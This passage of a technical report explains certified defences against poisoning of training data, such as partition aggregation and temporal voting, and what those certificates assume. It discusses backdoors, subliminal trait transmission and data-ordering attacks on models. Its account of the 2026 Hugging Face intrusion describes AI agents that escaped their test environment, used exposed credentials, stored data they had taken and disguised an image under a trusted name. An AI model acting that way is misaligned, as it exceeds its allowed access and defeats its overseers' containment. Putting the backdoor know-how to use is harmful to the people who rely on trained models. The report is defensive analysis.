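Generated training data raises a similar difficulty. Suppose the bank asks a language model to write 5,000 extra customer messages. If someone has tampered with that model or its instructions, all 5,000 messages may be affected. No plausible radius covers that many changes, so the bank has to treat the generator as trusted or confine its output to a few partitions. Putting all the messages in one partition means they can change at most one vote, but then only one of the 200 models learns from them.

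An attacker could also reach every partition less visibly if the bank fine-tunes the generator on its contributors' messages to make the generated text resemble real mail. One poisoned contributor could then influence every generated message, and so every partition. This breaks the same premise that Levine and Feizi's shared normalisation constants break. The argument would still hold if each partition had its own generator, trained only on that partition's data.

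A dishonest annotator can have the same effect. If ten annotators each label 2,400 of the bank's messages, one of them can corrupt 2,400 labels, which is more than any of the radii discussed here. For labels, the bank would have to partition the data by annotator.

#### Adding up several sources

Real datasets mix sources, and the certificate applies to all of them together. For partition aggregation, the developer can convert each route into the number of partitions it can reach. Suppose the bank partitions messages by contributor, places the generated messages in one partition and adds some pages from public forums. It then estimates what one attacker could control:

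| Route | Most that an attacker could control | Partitions reached |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors | 12 people | 12 |
| Language model that generates messages | All of its output | 1 |
| Forum pages, hashed individually | 25 added pages | 25 |
| Total | | 38 |

The total is below 50, so the certificate covers an attacker who uses all three routes at once. If the bank had hashed the generated messages individually, those messages alone could have reached all 200 partitions.

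The table's results are only as reliable as the figures in its middle column. The figure of 12 contributors needs evidence about account security, and the figure of 25 pages needs evidence about who can post on the forums and how many posts the bank collects. If 25 is only the number of suspicious pages the bank found last year, it leaves out any attacks the bank missed and doesn't limit how many pages a future attacker could corrupt.

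### Budgets in time

Some data sources have no credible limit on how much poisoned data an attacker can add. As Wang and Feizi point out, an attacker can always post more poisoned material online, and one person can pose as many users.

 Their paper, *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023), therefore limits when the attacker is active and leaves the number of poisoned examples unlimited. It uses two measures:

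earliness = end of data collection − date of the earliest poisoned example + 1

duration = date of the latest poisoned example − date of the earliest + 1

If collection ends in December and the poisoned examples date from September and October, the earliness is four months and the duration is two.

The matching defence is a vote among models trained on data from different periods. Suppose the bank trains one model each month, using only that month's messages, and takes a majority vote of the latest 24. An attack that began in the last 11 months can affect only the latest 11 models. If all 24 agree on a message, the 13 older models are still a majority, so the attack cannot change the answer, however many messages the attacker planted.

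A limit on the attack's duration works similarly. If each model trains on the latest n months of data, an attack lasting τ months can affect at most τ + n − 1 models. For example, an 11-month attack can affect up to 11 models if each trains on one month of data, as can a nine-month attack if each trains on three months.

Wang and Feizi tested the method on about 192,000 news headlines from 2012 to 2017, which a model had to sort into 41 categories. With 24 monthly models, they certified a sizeable share of the test headlines against attacks that began as much as eight to 11 months earlier, or that lasted as long as six to nine months. The task was hard even without an attack, and a single model trained on the latest month's data was right only 54% of the time.

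Older data can also lower accuracy when there is no attack. For world news, a model trained on the latest month was right 59% of the time, but one trained on the latest 12 months was right only 26%. A vote that draws on much older data gains robustness but may be less accurate on current data.

#### Whether the dates are reliable

The proof assumes that an attacker cannot give a poisoned example a date outside the attack period. That is reasonable for a newspaper's publication dates or a bank's own server logs, but it fails for dates that the contributor types in.

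Expired domains are harder to handle because the dataset's list may date an image to 2021 even though the attacker bought the domain and replaced the image last week. A developer who relied on the listed date would put new poison into a model meant for old data. The date the developer first downloaded the file is safer, but it helps only if the developer has collected data continuously. After one bulk download, every file has the same date, and a vote over time offers no protection.

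A time limit suits an attacker who can send many messages but will not stay active for long, and it does not cover someone who plants one message a month for two years. A limit on the number of poisoned messages covers that attacker better, and Wang and Feizi note that the same vote can support both kinds of limit. When each model uses only one month of data, a poisoned message can change only one vote, so a unanimous vote of 24 models also tolerates any 11 insertions or deletions.

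The bank could support a limit on duration with its records of how long compromised accounts stayed active before staff closed them. If the longest case was three months, a certificate that covers nine months leaves some margin. However, the records include only attacks that someone discovered, and the longest-running attacks are the most likely to be missing.

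## The parts of the pipeline assumed to be untouched

A poisoning budget limits what an attacker can do to the training examples. The proofs also depend on the assumption, whether or not it is stated, that the attacker cannot change other parts of the pipeline, such as the training program, its random seed and the model the developer starts from.

Sosnin and colleagues state explicitly that their attacker knows everything about the training run but can act only through the permitted changes to the examples. A developer can therefore publish the training code without weakening a certificate based on this assumption, but needs evidence that an attacker can't edit the code.

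### How many votes a shared component can move

In the bank example, there are 200 models and the fraud report has a radius of 50. The vote-counting proof depends on how many models have changed, not why, so the same arithmetic applies when something other than a training message is corrupted. A corrupted component counts as one lost vote for each model that depends on it.

| What the attacker controls | Models it can change | Radius left for other attacks |
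|---|---|---|
| One inserted training message | 1 | 49 |
| An annotator who labels the data in 30 partitions | 30 | 20 |
| A pretrained model that 50 partitions start from | 50 | 0 |
| A spelling corrector that processes every message | 200 | No guarantee |

The radius cannot exceed half the number of models, so no certificate of this kind covers a component that more than half of them share. Adding partitions doesn't help if every new model depends on the same component. The bank has to split up the component, as it could with annotators, or find separate evidence that nobody has tampered with it.

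This is a worst-case count. A fault in the spelling corrector might change no votes, but the certificate gives no reason to expect that.

### Inputs that arrive without labels

In the label-only version of partition aggregation, all the models share, by design, visual features learned from the unlabelled images. For CIFAR-10 and the German traffic sign dataset, Levine and Feizi add only a linear classifier for each partition. Each partition has its own labels, but most of the models' information about images comes from the shared features.

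Assuming the images are untouched brings large gains. With 50 partitions of the traffic-sign data, the vote's accuracy rises from 89% to 97%. The most extreme result comes from a version specialised for telling handwritten 1s from 7s. It classifies 95.5% of test images correctly, and each of those classifications withstands 5,952 label changes in a training set of 13,007.

A classifier could hardly stay accurate with wrong labels on 46% of its data unless the images alone already separated the two digits. The labels then do little more than identify which group is which digit. An attacker who can change only labels can therefore do almost no damage, but one who can change images can disrupt the separation that the classifier mainly relies on.

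The theorem for this version also assumes that no image appears twice with different labels. Levine and Feizi note that an attacker who can change only labels cannot create such duplicates, but real datasets may already contain them, for example because two annotators labelled the same photograph. A developer can check by searching for identical inputs, and would need a more complicated analysis if the search found any.

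A developer can reasonably trust the inputs when it produced them itself and only the labels come from outside. For example, before a hospital sends its own scans to a labelling company, it can compute a cryptographic digest of each scan, a short code that changes if the file changes. When the labels come back, the hospital attaches them to its own copies of the scans. A developer that uses images from the open web has no trustworthy originals to compare them with.

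### One pretrained model under every partition

Ghitu and Wicker's language-model certificates also depend on shared components. In one experiment, they split 50,000 examples of software-tool use into 500 partitions of 100 and fine-tuned the same open model, OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, on each. In another, they split preference data, which shows which of two responses people preferred, into 20 partitions. They state that their alignment certificates cover only manipulation of the preference data.

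A backdoor in the starting model could therefore be in all 500 fine-tuned models. The certificate would still be true, because changing a few fine-tuning examples wouldn't alter the answer.

OLMo chose the right tool in 40% of cases before any fine-tuning, and the ensemble did so in 67% afterwards, which gives a rough idea of how much of the ensemble's accuracy comes from its starting model. Ghitu and Wicker also tried a version that needs less compute. It freezes the first 13 layers of the network and trains only the last three, so the models in the ensemble share even more of their weights.

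Checking the digest of a downloaded pretrained model confirms that the file is the one the publisher released, but shows nothing about how the publisher trained the model. A pretrained language model has usually learned from web text, which outsiders can poison, and its publisher may have no certificate for that stage. Later training on clean data may weaken a backdoor, but the experiments of Souly and colleagues do not show that it reliably removes one.

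The same attacker can also affect the models through both the bank's own training data and the pretrained model. The bank earlier allowed for 25 poisoned forum pages, which could reach 25 partitions. If the publisher of the pretrained model scraped the same forum, those pages may already have influenced all 200 models.

#### Starting from several models

The bank could spread the risk by using pretrained models from different publishers. With four starting models and 50 partitions for each, one corrupted starting model uses up the whole radius of 50. With ten starting models and 20 partitions for each, one corrupted starting model leaves a radius of 30. These figures assume that the votes stay the same, but they would probably change because some of the ten models would be worse than the one the bank would have chosen.

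The calculation also requires the ten models to fail independently. Publishers train on much of the same web text, and some train on the output of a competitor's model. The ten models may therefore represent three or four independent sources, and the bank would have to ask each publisher where its data came from to find out.

### Traits carried by generated data

Research on trait transmission gives a reason to doubt that it is enough for people to read the training examples a model generates and discard the suspicious ones. This would be easier than the options in the previous section, which were to trust the model or confine it to a few partitions.

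The central experiment is in *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), which Banerjee summarises in an essay on protecting AI systems from tampering. A teacher model instructed to prefer owls wrote sequences of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on those numbers also came to prefer owls, although the data never mentioned them. The effect appeared only when the two shared the same base model.

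Banerjee infers that a compromised version of a developer's own model could pass on harmful behaviour through data that looks harmless. This extrapolates from a preference for owls to a deliberate attack on a production system, which is much harder. But the condition about the base model is easy to meet by accident. The bank meets it if it generates messages with the same model that it fine-tunes, which is probably the most convenient arrangement.

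Using a generator from a different model family would be a sensible precaution, but a proof can't rely on it, because the need for a common base has only been observed in the models used in these experiments.

People can also miss a problem in data that they can read. Banerjee describes work in which researchers fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless biographical details that fit Adolf Hitler, none of which identified him on its own. The model adopted a broadly harmful Hitler persona. A reviewer checking the examples one at a time would have had no obvious reason to reject any of them.

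### Training code, seed and data order

A certificate applies only to models trained by the procedure its proof describes. If someone turns off gradient clipping in the code, the bounds that *Abstract Gradient Training* computes do not apply to the resulting model. Evidence that the code follows the procedure includes review by someone other than its writer, signed versions, and a fixed list of dependencies with a digest for each.

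Testing the finished model can't replace this evidence. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues consider a customer who pays an untrustworthy contractor to train a classifier. They prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that the contractor can keep a secret way to change the classifier's answer to any input by altering the input slightly, and that no efficient test could distinguish this classifier from one trained honestly.

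One of their constructions hides the backdoor from a customer who can only send inputs to the model and observe the outputs. For certain simpler kinds of model, they prove the stronger result that even a customer who examines all the parameters and the training data can't detect the backdoor. In that case, the contractor runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. These proofs show that such backdoors can exist, but they don't show that anyone has planted one in a commercial system.

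#### Who chooses the seed

Partition aggregation and the methods that track parameters need a fixed seed, which can be public. Random sampling and differential privacy need random draws that the attacker can't predict while the data can still change.

It matters in every case who picks the seed. Levine and Feizi use each partition's number as its seed, which leaves little to choose. A developer who needs unpredictable draws could freeze the data and code, publish digests of both, and take the seed from a later public lottery. An attacker couldn't have known the result before the freeze, and an auditor can look it up. A contractor who has to use that seed also loses the freedom that the backdoor through random numbers requires, as long as someone checks that the contractor used it.

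Publishing the seed is a bad idea when the developer also relies on differential privacy to protect people in the data, because anyone with the seed could use it to reproduce the noise and subtract it. An auditor can check the seed confidentially instead.

#### Attacks that change only the order

*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov et al., 2021) studies an attacker who controls only the order in which the training program receives its examples. This attacker could slow learning, stop it or plant a backdoor, because each update depends on which examples share a batch and when the batch arrives.

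The attacker doesn't add, remove or edit any examples. The symmetric difference between the clean and attacked datasets is empty, so the attack fits within every poisoning budget, and the digest of every example still matches.

Partition aggregation sorts the examples first, so an attacker would have to change the training program itself to control their order. When a method assumes a fixed order, its certificate remains true even if an attacker chose that order. But the certificate compares the models that clean and poisoned data would produce in that order, so if the order is harmful, both models may give the same wrong answer.

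The developer can compute the data order from the seed and keep a digest of each batch as training runs. An auditor with the data and the seed can then recompute the digests and compare them with the developer's.

### The rule that assigns partitions

Other steps before the hash, besides removing duplicates, can also let one inserted message affect several partitions. Suppose the bank first deletes the 100 most common phrases in the dataset, to remove email signatures, and then hashes what remains of each message. An attacker who adds a few messages can change which phrases are on the list, and many honest messages then move to new partitions.

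One test catches many such faults. The developer adds one message to a copy of the dataset, repeats the whole process, and compares the digests of the 200 partitions with the originals. Exactly one should differ. The test should include odd cases, such as empty messages, very long ones and near-copies of existing ones. Someone also has to read the code, because even several hundred tests might miss the fault with the phrases, since most single messages wouldn't alter the list.

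The hash should also return the same value for the same input every time. Python's built-in hash of a string normally changes whenever the program restarts. A developer could still train a working ensemble with it, but an auditor repeating the process would get different partitions and couldn't confirm the original ones.

### People and hosts with write access

An employee who can edit the bank's stored dataset can alter all 24,000 messages about as easily as 50. The bank is therefore trusting everyone with write access, including administrators and any company that hosts the data.

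Banerjee points out that post-training data, such as fine-tuning examples, mostly come from private sources, so an attacker usually needs inside access to poison them. An insider can also study the filters meant to catch bad data. Someone with access to the deployment servers could replace the finished model without touching the data. Banerjee proposes keeping a signed record of how the developer trained the model and on what data, and regularly comparing the running model with a reference digest.

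#### What the 2026 intrusion shows about hosted data

Hugging Face hosts models and datasets that many developers download. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. For anyone who trains on data hosted there, the main question is whether the agents changed any of it.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), from 16 July, reports that the company had verified that its software images and published packages were clean. Its finding for public models, datasets and hosted applications is weaker: the company had found "no evidence of tampering". A later technical timeline, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the agents accessed five customer datasets, apparently connected with the cybersecurity challenges they were trying to solve, and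 states outright that no other customer-facing models or datasets were affected.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, describes several writes. An agent found 14 exposed user credentials and confirmed that the accounts had write access. Agents published their own datasets, and one agent "repurposed" a public dataset repository to store private data it had taken. The report doesn't name the owner of that repository. Agents also modified a private source-code repository and opened a draft change, but the branch disappeared without being merged or released.

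That last detail seems to conflict with noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a second-hand summary which reports that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits or branches. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes the finding more narrowly, saying that no unauthorised change shipped. On that reading, the accounts agree. Dubach also warns that the absence of a tampered package doesn't mean the agents lacked write access.

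Agents wrote to hosted repositories and added files to at least one public dataset repository. The accounts don't establish that they altered anyone's existing training examples or the parameters of any hosted model, but they also don't prove that every hosted file stayed the same. A developer who downloaded a dataset that week can check whether that copy was altered if someone recorded the dataset's digest beforehand.

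#### Data that acts on the pipeline

The agents got into Hugging Face through a malicious dataset that was able to run code when the company's system processed it. Levine and Feizi's proof covers inserted examples with any content, but it assumes that the pipeline only reads that content as data and never executes it. If loading one file can run a program, that file could alter the other partitions, the training code or the vote count, and the certificate would still count it as one insertion.

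A developer can support the premise by accepting only plain data formats and by loading outside files in an isolated process that can't write to the rest of the dataset.

In another case from OpenAI's report, agents got an internal software store to keep their own image under the name of a trusted one. OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload ran it. A training job that loads "the March dataset" by name is open to the same kind of substitution unless it also checks the file's digest as it loads and stops if the digest doesn't match.

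### The labelled test set

Certified accuracy depends on test labels, as do most decisions about which defence to deploy, though a certificate for a single prediction does not. No poisoning budget covers the test set, which is usually much smaller than the training set and therefore easier to corrupt.

Suppose the bank tests its ensemble on 1,000 messages, of which 12 describe a new kind of fraud. The ensemble gets all 12 wrong, by large majorities of its votes. If someone changes those 12 labels to match the wrong answers, measured accuracy rises by only 1.2 percentage points, which nobody is likely to question. But the score on the new fraud goes from 0 out of 12 to 12 out of 12, and if the majorities are large enough, all 12 now count towards certified accuracy.

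If training and test messages come from the same contributors, one of them can also corrupt the test set without a break-in, by placing matching errors in both sets. The model's mistakes will then be scored as correct.

The best evidence that the test set is untouched is that it came from a separate source, was labelled by people who had no part in labelling the training data, and had a digest recorded before training began. Independent relabelling also helps. If 12 of the 1,000 labels are wrong, relabelling 300 messages chosen at random will find at least one of the errors about 99% of the time. If only two are wrong, it will miss both about half the time. For rare and important categories, the bank should relabel every message.

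### Construction, inspection and convention

Developers' reasons for trusting components vary widely in quality. They can trust a component by construction if the process leaves something an outsider can recompute, or by inspection if someone looked for a problem and didn't find one. Much of the remaining trust is by convention, where developers assume a component is probably fine because everyone uses it.

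| Component | Evidence by construction | Evidence by inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | Signed versions that an outsider can run | Review by someone other than the writer |
| Random seed | Partition numbers, or a public draw after the data and code are frozen | Very little, since a harmful seed can look like any other |
| Data order | Sorting by content, or an order computed from the seed | Comparison of logged batches with the expected ones |
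| Partition hash | A rule that reads one example at a time | Adding single messages and comparing partitions |
| Unlabelled inputs | Digests made where the inputs originate | Searches for duplicates and outliers |
| Pretrained model | A training run that outsiders can repeat, which is rarely available | Tests of behaviour, which can miss a backdoor |
| Stored data | A signed snapshot, checked as training loads it | Comparison with an older backup |
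| Labelled test set | A snapshot sealed before training | Independent relabelling |

A signed snapshot is a fixed copy of the data with a digest and a digital signature. It reveals only changes made after the signing. Even this depends on who holds the key, because an employee who can both edit the data and sign the snapshot can change the data and then sign it again.

Inspecting a model often depends on guarantees about how it was built. Banerjee suggests running the entire training set through the finished model and watching for misbehaviour. If the data contain the trigger for a backdoor, this should set it off. The method needs a guarantee that these are the data the model was trained on, a lot of computing power, and some idea of what misbehaviour to look for. It could also miss a trigger that the model inferred from other examples and never saw in training.

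Wide use is some evidence that a pretrained model is sound, because thousands of users would probably notice obvious failures. They wouldn't necessarily notice a backdoor meant for one bank, and popularity makes a component a better target. Levine and Feizi corrected the shared normalisation constants in a published training procedure, the sort of code that people reuse without checking.

### What deterministic training demands

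Reproducible training gives the strongest combined check on the code, seed and data order, because an auditor can repeat the run and compare the resulting parameters. The proof for partition aggregation also requires training to be deterministic.

On modern hardware, sorting the examples and fixing the seed may not be enough, because computers round numbers, so a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. A graphics processor splits large sums among many small units, which may finish in a different order each time. Over thousands of updates, the rounding differences can grow enough to change a model's vote on a close case.

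PyTorch, the software Levine and Feizi used, has a setting that restricts it to deterministic operations, which often slows it down. Results can still differ between software versions and types of processor. A developer who wants others to be able to repeat a run therefore has to record the hardware, the drivers, every software version and the number of machines that shared the work.

If full determinism isn't possible, the bank can train the 200 models twice on the same data and count the votes that differ. If three differ, it could use a radius of 47 instead of 50. That margin would be reasonable, but it is based on only two runs, and a third might change five votes.

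The amount of computation an audit needs depends mostly on the size of the models. An auditor could retrain Levine and Feizi's 3,000 small MNIST models in less than a day on one graphics processor. Few auditors could repeat all of a large language model's training, but they could check parts of it. If the developer saved the parameters at 1,000 points during training, an auditor could pick 20 of the intervals between them at random and repeat the training in those. This would detect tampering in 100 intervals about 88% of the time, but tampering in a single interval only 2% of the time.

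## What an unchanged prediction does and does not protect

If the bank has good evidence for its poisoning budget and for every component it trusts, the certificate for the fraud report guarantees that the answer stays the same. But the bank wants customers who report fraud to reach the fraud team. An unchanged answer achieves that only if the original answer was right and the bank computed a certificate for the messages that matter most.

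### Data that may already contain poison

The bank has only the messages it collected, and an attacker may have planted some of them. Levine and Feizi's theorem applies whether the starting set is clean or poisoned, so the radius of 50 still holds if the collected messages differ from the unknown clean ones by at most 50 insertions and deletions.

Messages that the attacker suppressed also count as changes. If someone removed 30 genuine fraud reports before the bank collected its data, the clean set contains 30 messages that the bank has never seen. These removals use up 30 of the 50 changes and leave no trace in the collected data.

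Some threat models cover only one kind of change, so the direction of the change matters. A developer who suspects that someone inserted examples needs a certificate against removals, because removing those examples from the collected set restores the clean set.

A large radius is not evidence that the data are clean. Suppose 110 of the 200 models would have voted "fraud report" for some message and 90 "card problem". An attacker plants 60 messages in 60 different partitions, and 60 models switch. The vote is now 150 to 50 for "card problem", which gives the wrong answer a radius of about 50, the same as for the genuine fraud report. The theorem still holds, because the attacker made 60 changes, which is more than the radius. An attack that changes an answer always leaves a radius smaller than the number of changes made, but the bank can't use this to detect the attack unless it already knows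 how many changes the attacker could have made.

### Certifying that an answer is right

A prediction can be certified as unchanged under poisoning and still be wrong. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a learner that answers "negative" to every input, whatever its training data. No amount of poison changes its answers, so all of them, including the wrong ones, are certified for any budget. *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (2021) deliberately defines certificates without requiring correctness, because a learner usually has no way to check whether its prediction is correct.

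Balcan and colleagues propose a stronger guarantee, that the answer is correct as long as the attacker stays within the budget. The learner considers every rule that makes few enough errors on the collected data that it could be the true one. If all of those rules agree on an input, their shared answer must be right; otherwise, the learner abstains.

Suppose a training set has 1,000 payments, one for each whole number of pounds up to £1,000, and the labels switch from "legitimate" to "fraud" at £700. Assume that payments are fraudulent exactly when they are above some true threshold. If an attacker corrupted at most ten payments, the true threshold makes at most ten errors on the collected data, so it lies between about £690 and £710. A payment of £800 is then certainly fraudulent. A threshold above £800 would make about 100 errors, so this prediction stays correct as long as the number of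 corrupted payments is well below 100. With up to ten corrupted payments, the learner has to abstain on a payment of £705, because the true threshold could be on either side of it.

Balcan and colleagues prove that no learner can do better, because an input on which the remaining rules disagree could belong to either class. But the guarantee also assumes that the true rule belongs to the family the learner considers. Real fraud doesn't follow a threshold, so this assumption fails for a family of threshold rules. When no rule in the family is perfect, Balcan and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee that the attacker can cause a mistake only where every low-error rule in the family is also mistaken.

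A larger family of rules makes the premise more plausible but the guarantee less useful. *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* (Blum and Saless, 2024) points out that the learner must abstain whenever two rules that perfectly fit the training data disagree on the input. A large neural network can usually fit its training data and still give either answer to a new message, so the learner would nearly always abstain. Blum and Saless modify the definition so that it can give useful guarantees for flexible families.

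A developer who uses neural networks can instead measure stability and correctness separately. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022) makes this separation mathematically, between stability, which doesn't depend on the true labels, and ordinary error, which doesn't depend on the attacker. Suppose the bank's ensemble misclassifies 3% of a trusted test set, and 4% of the test messages have a radius below 10. Then at least 93% of the messages are still classified correctly under any attack of up to 10 changes.

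### Averages and the messages that matter

That 93% is an average, and the remaining 7% may include most of the messages the bank cares about. Suppose customers have started reporting a new scam involving fake delivery fees. The bank tests its ensemble on 10,000 messages and counts those the ensemble classifies correctly with a radius of at least 10. The last column shows the loss if all the remaining messages went to the wrong team.

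| Kind of message | Test messages | Correct, radius at least 10 | Share | Cost of one error | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General question | 7,000 | 6,720 | 96% | £1 | £280 |
| Card problem | 2,000 | 1,840 | 92% | £20 | £3,200 |
| Familiar fraud | 950 | 931 | 98% | £5,000 | £95,000 |
| Delivery scam | 50 | 10 | 20% | £5,000 | £200,000 |
| All | 10,000 | 9,501 | 95% | | £298,480 |

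Certified accuracy is 95%. It would still be about 95% if the ensemble had certified all 50 scam messages or none of them, because they make up only 0.5% of the test set. But they account for two-thirds of the possible loss.

Partition aggregation tends to do badly on rare cases. If 120 of the bank's 24,000 training messages describe the scam, and a hash spreads them over 200 partitions, about 110 partitions will contain none. Models trained without an example of the scam may classify a question about a delivery fee as a general question. If all 110 models do this and the other 90 vote "fraud report", the ensemble gives the wrong answer with a certified radius of nine or ten. With 50 partitions, only about four would lack an example, but no certified radius could exceed 25.

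Reporting results by category would reveal the problem, although with only 50 test messages the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%. The bank can also use certificates on live messages, because computing a radius doesn't require the correct label. It could send every message with a radius below 10 to a member of staff, which would catch unstable answers but not wrong answers that are stable. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) describes this use of a certificate, in which the model abstains whenever the check fails.

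### Triggers in the input

An attacker uses a backdoor by adding a trigger to a message, which makes it a different input. Each certificate covers one exact input, so a certificate for the original message doesn't cover the version with the trigger.

Suppose the attacker has planted messages containing the phrase "as agreed with Priya" and labelled them "card problem". The fraud report from earlier, which doesn't contain the phrase, still gets 150 votes for "fraud report" and 49 for "card problem", a radius of 50. That figure reveals nothing about the backdoor. The result for the same report with the phrase added depends on how many messages the attacker planted:

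- With 20 planted messages, at most 20 models switch, and the vote is 130 to 69. The radius is 30, which exceeds the 20 changes, so the certificate correctly shows that the backdoor has failed on this message.
- With 60, the vote could be 90 to 109. The ensemble gives the attacker's answer with a radius of about nine, and the certificate offers no protection against 60 changes.

If the bank computes the radius on each message as it arrives, it needs no separate limit on triggers, because the certificate compares clean and poisoned training on the same input, including any phrase the attacker added. The phrase could still affect the prediction, since a cleanly trained model might also respond badly to it, as ImageNet models do to an added tennis ball.

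The bank does need a limit on changes to the input if it certifies a test set in advance and wants the results to hold when an attacker later adds a trigger. It also needs one if it wants a message to get the same answer with the trigger as without it. Rose and Oprea give this stronger guarantee by comparing clean data and a clean input with poisoned data and an altered input.

Their limits are small. In the backdoor experiments, the trigger could change an MNIST digit by at most 1 in the ℓ2 norm, which is enough to turn one pixel from black to white. Adding a white square of nine pixels to a black background is a change of 3, which exceeds that limit. For CIFAR-10, the limit was 0.5. A pixel-based limit also doesn't clearly apply to a phrase added to an email, so a text system needs a different measure of change or a certificate for each message as received.

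### Why certificates for single words fail

Language models make it harder to choose which property to guarantee, because they produce long sequences instead of picking from a few classes. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write about 10^470 different 100-token texts. Ghitu and Wicker ask which of the possible changes to the output a certificate should rule out.

An ensemble can vote on each token, with a radius computed for each vote, but each radius holds only if the earlier tokens stay the same. Suppose a bank's assistant writes "Pay Khan £500", and the votes for the three words have radii of 9, 2 and 8. An attacker who can make three changes may be able to replace "Khan", and the models would then vote on the amount after a different name. The radius of 8 for "£500" would no longer apply, because it was computed from the votes that followed "Pay Khan".

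Ghitu and Wicker take the smallest radius in the sequence, here 2. An attacker limited to two changes can't alter the first word, so the models vote on the second word with the same preceding text. The second word can't change either, and the same reasoning applies to every later word. A single close vote therefore limits the guarantee for everything that follows.

### Stability and validity

Ghitu and Wicker use "stability" to mean a guarantee that no token changes. This suits a chemical recipe, where 2.2 grams instead of 2.3 may matter. It is too strict for most text, because a reply that opens with "To clean the surface" instead of "You should clean the surface" violates the guarantee without causing harm.

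They therefore define a second property, validity, which holds if no permitted attack can make the model produce a specified harmful output. A reply to a question about cleaning could change in many ways and remain valid, as long as it doesn't tell the user to mix bleach with ammonia.

#### Targeted Partition Aggregation

Their algorithm, Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA), computes how many changes an attacker needs to make one chosen token win the vote. Suppose 20 models vote on the next word of a cleaning instruction:

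| Word | Votes |
|---|---|
| vinegar | 11 |
| water | 8 |
| ammonia | 1 |

Two changes can put "water" ahead of "vinegar" by 10 to 9, so the vote is stable against only one change. For the attacker to make "ammonia" win, it has to overtake both other words. The best strategy is to move votes from "vinegar" to "ammonia" until "vinegar" is level with "water", then to move votes from both.

After six changes, "ammonia" has seven votes. Both rivals must then have six or fewer, so "vinegar" has to lose five votes and "water" two. That makes seven, and the attacker has only six. A seventh change is enough. The vote is therefore valid against six changes, assuming that "ammonia" loses ties. More generally, the attacker needs the smallest n for which:

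sum over rivals of max(0, rival's votes − target's votes − n + 1) ≤ n

The proof makes the same worst-case assumption about each changed example as ordinary partition aggregation.

Validity helps most when the models split their votes among harmless answers. It doesn't help if all 20 vote for "vinegar", because an attacker needs 11 changes whether the goal is "ammonia" or any other word. It also doesn't help if 11 vote for "vinegar" and 9 for "ammonia", because two changes are enough for either goal.

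#### Certified lengths

Ghitu and Wicker tested both properties on three open models with one to four billion parameters, using the 20 partitions of preference data described earlier. To test validity, they took the harmful text from the dataset, which gives each prompt one harmless reply and one helpful but potentially unsafe reply.

The table gives the average number of tokens certified at each budget. The stability rows use a variant of the vote with a run-off between the leading choices, which gave the longest guarantees. The validity test is deliberately harder. It gives the models the unsafe reply up to each token and checks whether an attacker could induce the next one.

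| Model | Property | 1 change | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Stability | 8.1 | 6.6 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| | Validity | 20.8 | 19.7 | 19.3 | 14.7 | 9.2 |
| | Validity, batch of prompts | 26.1 | 25.6 | 25.0 | 24.2 | 22.9 |
| Gemma2-2B | Stability | 8.3 | 5.9 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| | Validity | 20.5 | 19.1 | 18.5 | 13.1 | 8.2 |
| | Validity, batch of prompts | 25.6 | 24.9 | 24.3 | 23.2 | 21.5 |
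| Qwen1.5-4B | Stability | 8.0 | 7.7 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| | Validity | 25.4 | 23.9 | 21.8 | 14.7 | 8.6 |
| | Validity, batch of prompts | 26.6 | 25.9 | 24.9 | 23.6 | 21.2 |

Stability covers about eight tokens against one change and about one token against nine changes, close to the most that 20 models can tolerate. Voting without the run-off did worse, covering half a token or less against nine changes. Stability therefore cannot certify a full reply. Validity extends much further, but only for the unsafe text that the researchers specified.

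The batch rows rely on a different guarantee. An attacker has to choose one set of examples to corrupt for all prompts, and the models worth corrupting for one prompt may not be the ones worth corrupting for another. An optimisation program finds the choice that changes the most predictions across a batch of 100 prompts, and the certificate gives the number of prompts whose predictions stay unchanged.

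The batch certificate doesn't identify which prompts it protects, so it has the same problem as an average. At nine changes, it protects the first token of the reply for 93% to 99% of prompts, depending on the model (the figures above 90% quoted earlier). Certificates for single prompts cover only 26% to 55%. A bank worried about one particular instruction needs the single-prompt certificate.

Ghitu and Wicker also apply the batch method to conversations. They count an attack as successful only if the harmful answer persists when the user asks "Are you sure?". That makes sense for advice, but an assistant that can make payments may already have sent the money before the user asks.

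#### Tool calls and the cost of voting

The strongest results came from an assistant that chooses among 150 software tools. Nearly all of the experiment's 500 fine-tuned models agreed in the typical case. The median radius was 249, just below the maximum of 250 that 500 models can certify. When most of each network was frozen, the median radius fell to 163 and accuracy fell from 67% to 54%.

The researchers treated every valid call other than the ensemble's choice as harmful, so the runner-up always counts as harmful and validity offers little advantage over stability. The high figures come from agreement among the models and don't show which third of the calls were wrong.

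One model answers in 0.3 seconds. Running all 500 in turn on a single graphics processor takes 150 seconds, or about 25 seconds with the frozen version. Running them all in parallel would bring the delay back to 0.3 seconds, but the developer would have to pay for enough hardware to run 500 models at once. For longer text, every model must also vote on each token before any can continue.

Voting on phrases of five tokens reduces the computation for validity to a fifth. However, it splits the vote when some models write "I am sorry" and others write "I'm sorry". In the experiments, later phrases were easier to certify than earlier ones because the models were often giving a standard refusal by then. A refusal is stable and harmless, but an assistant whose certificates come from refusals is of little use.

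#### What the backdoor experiment tested

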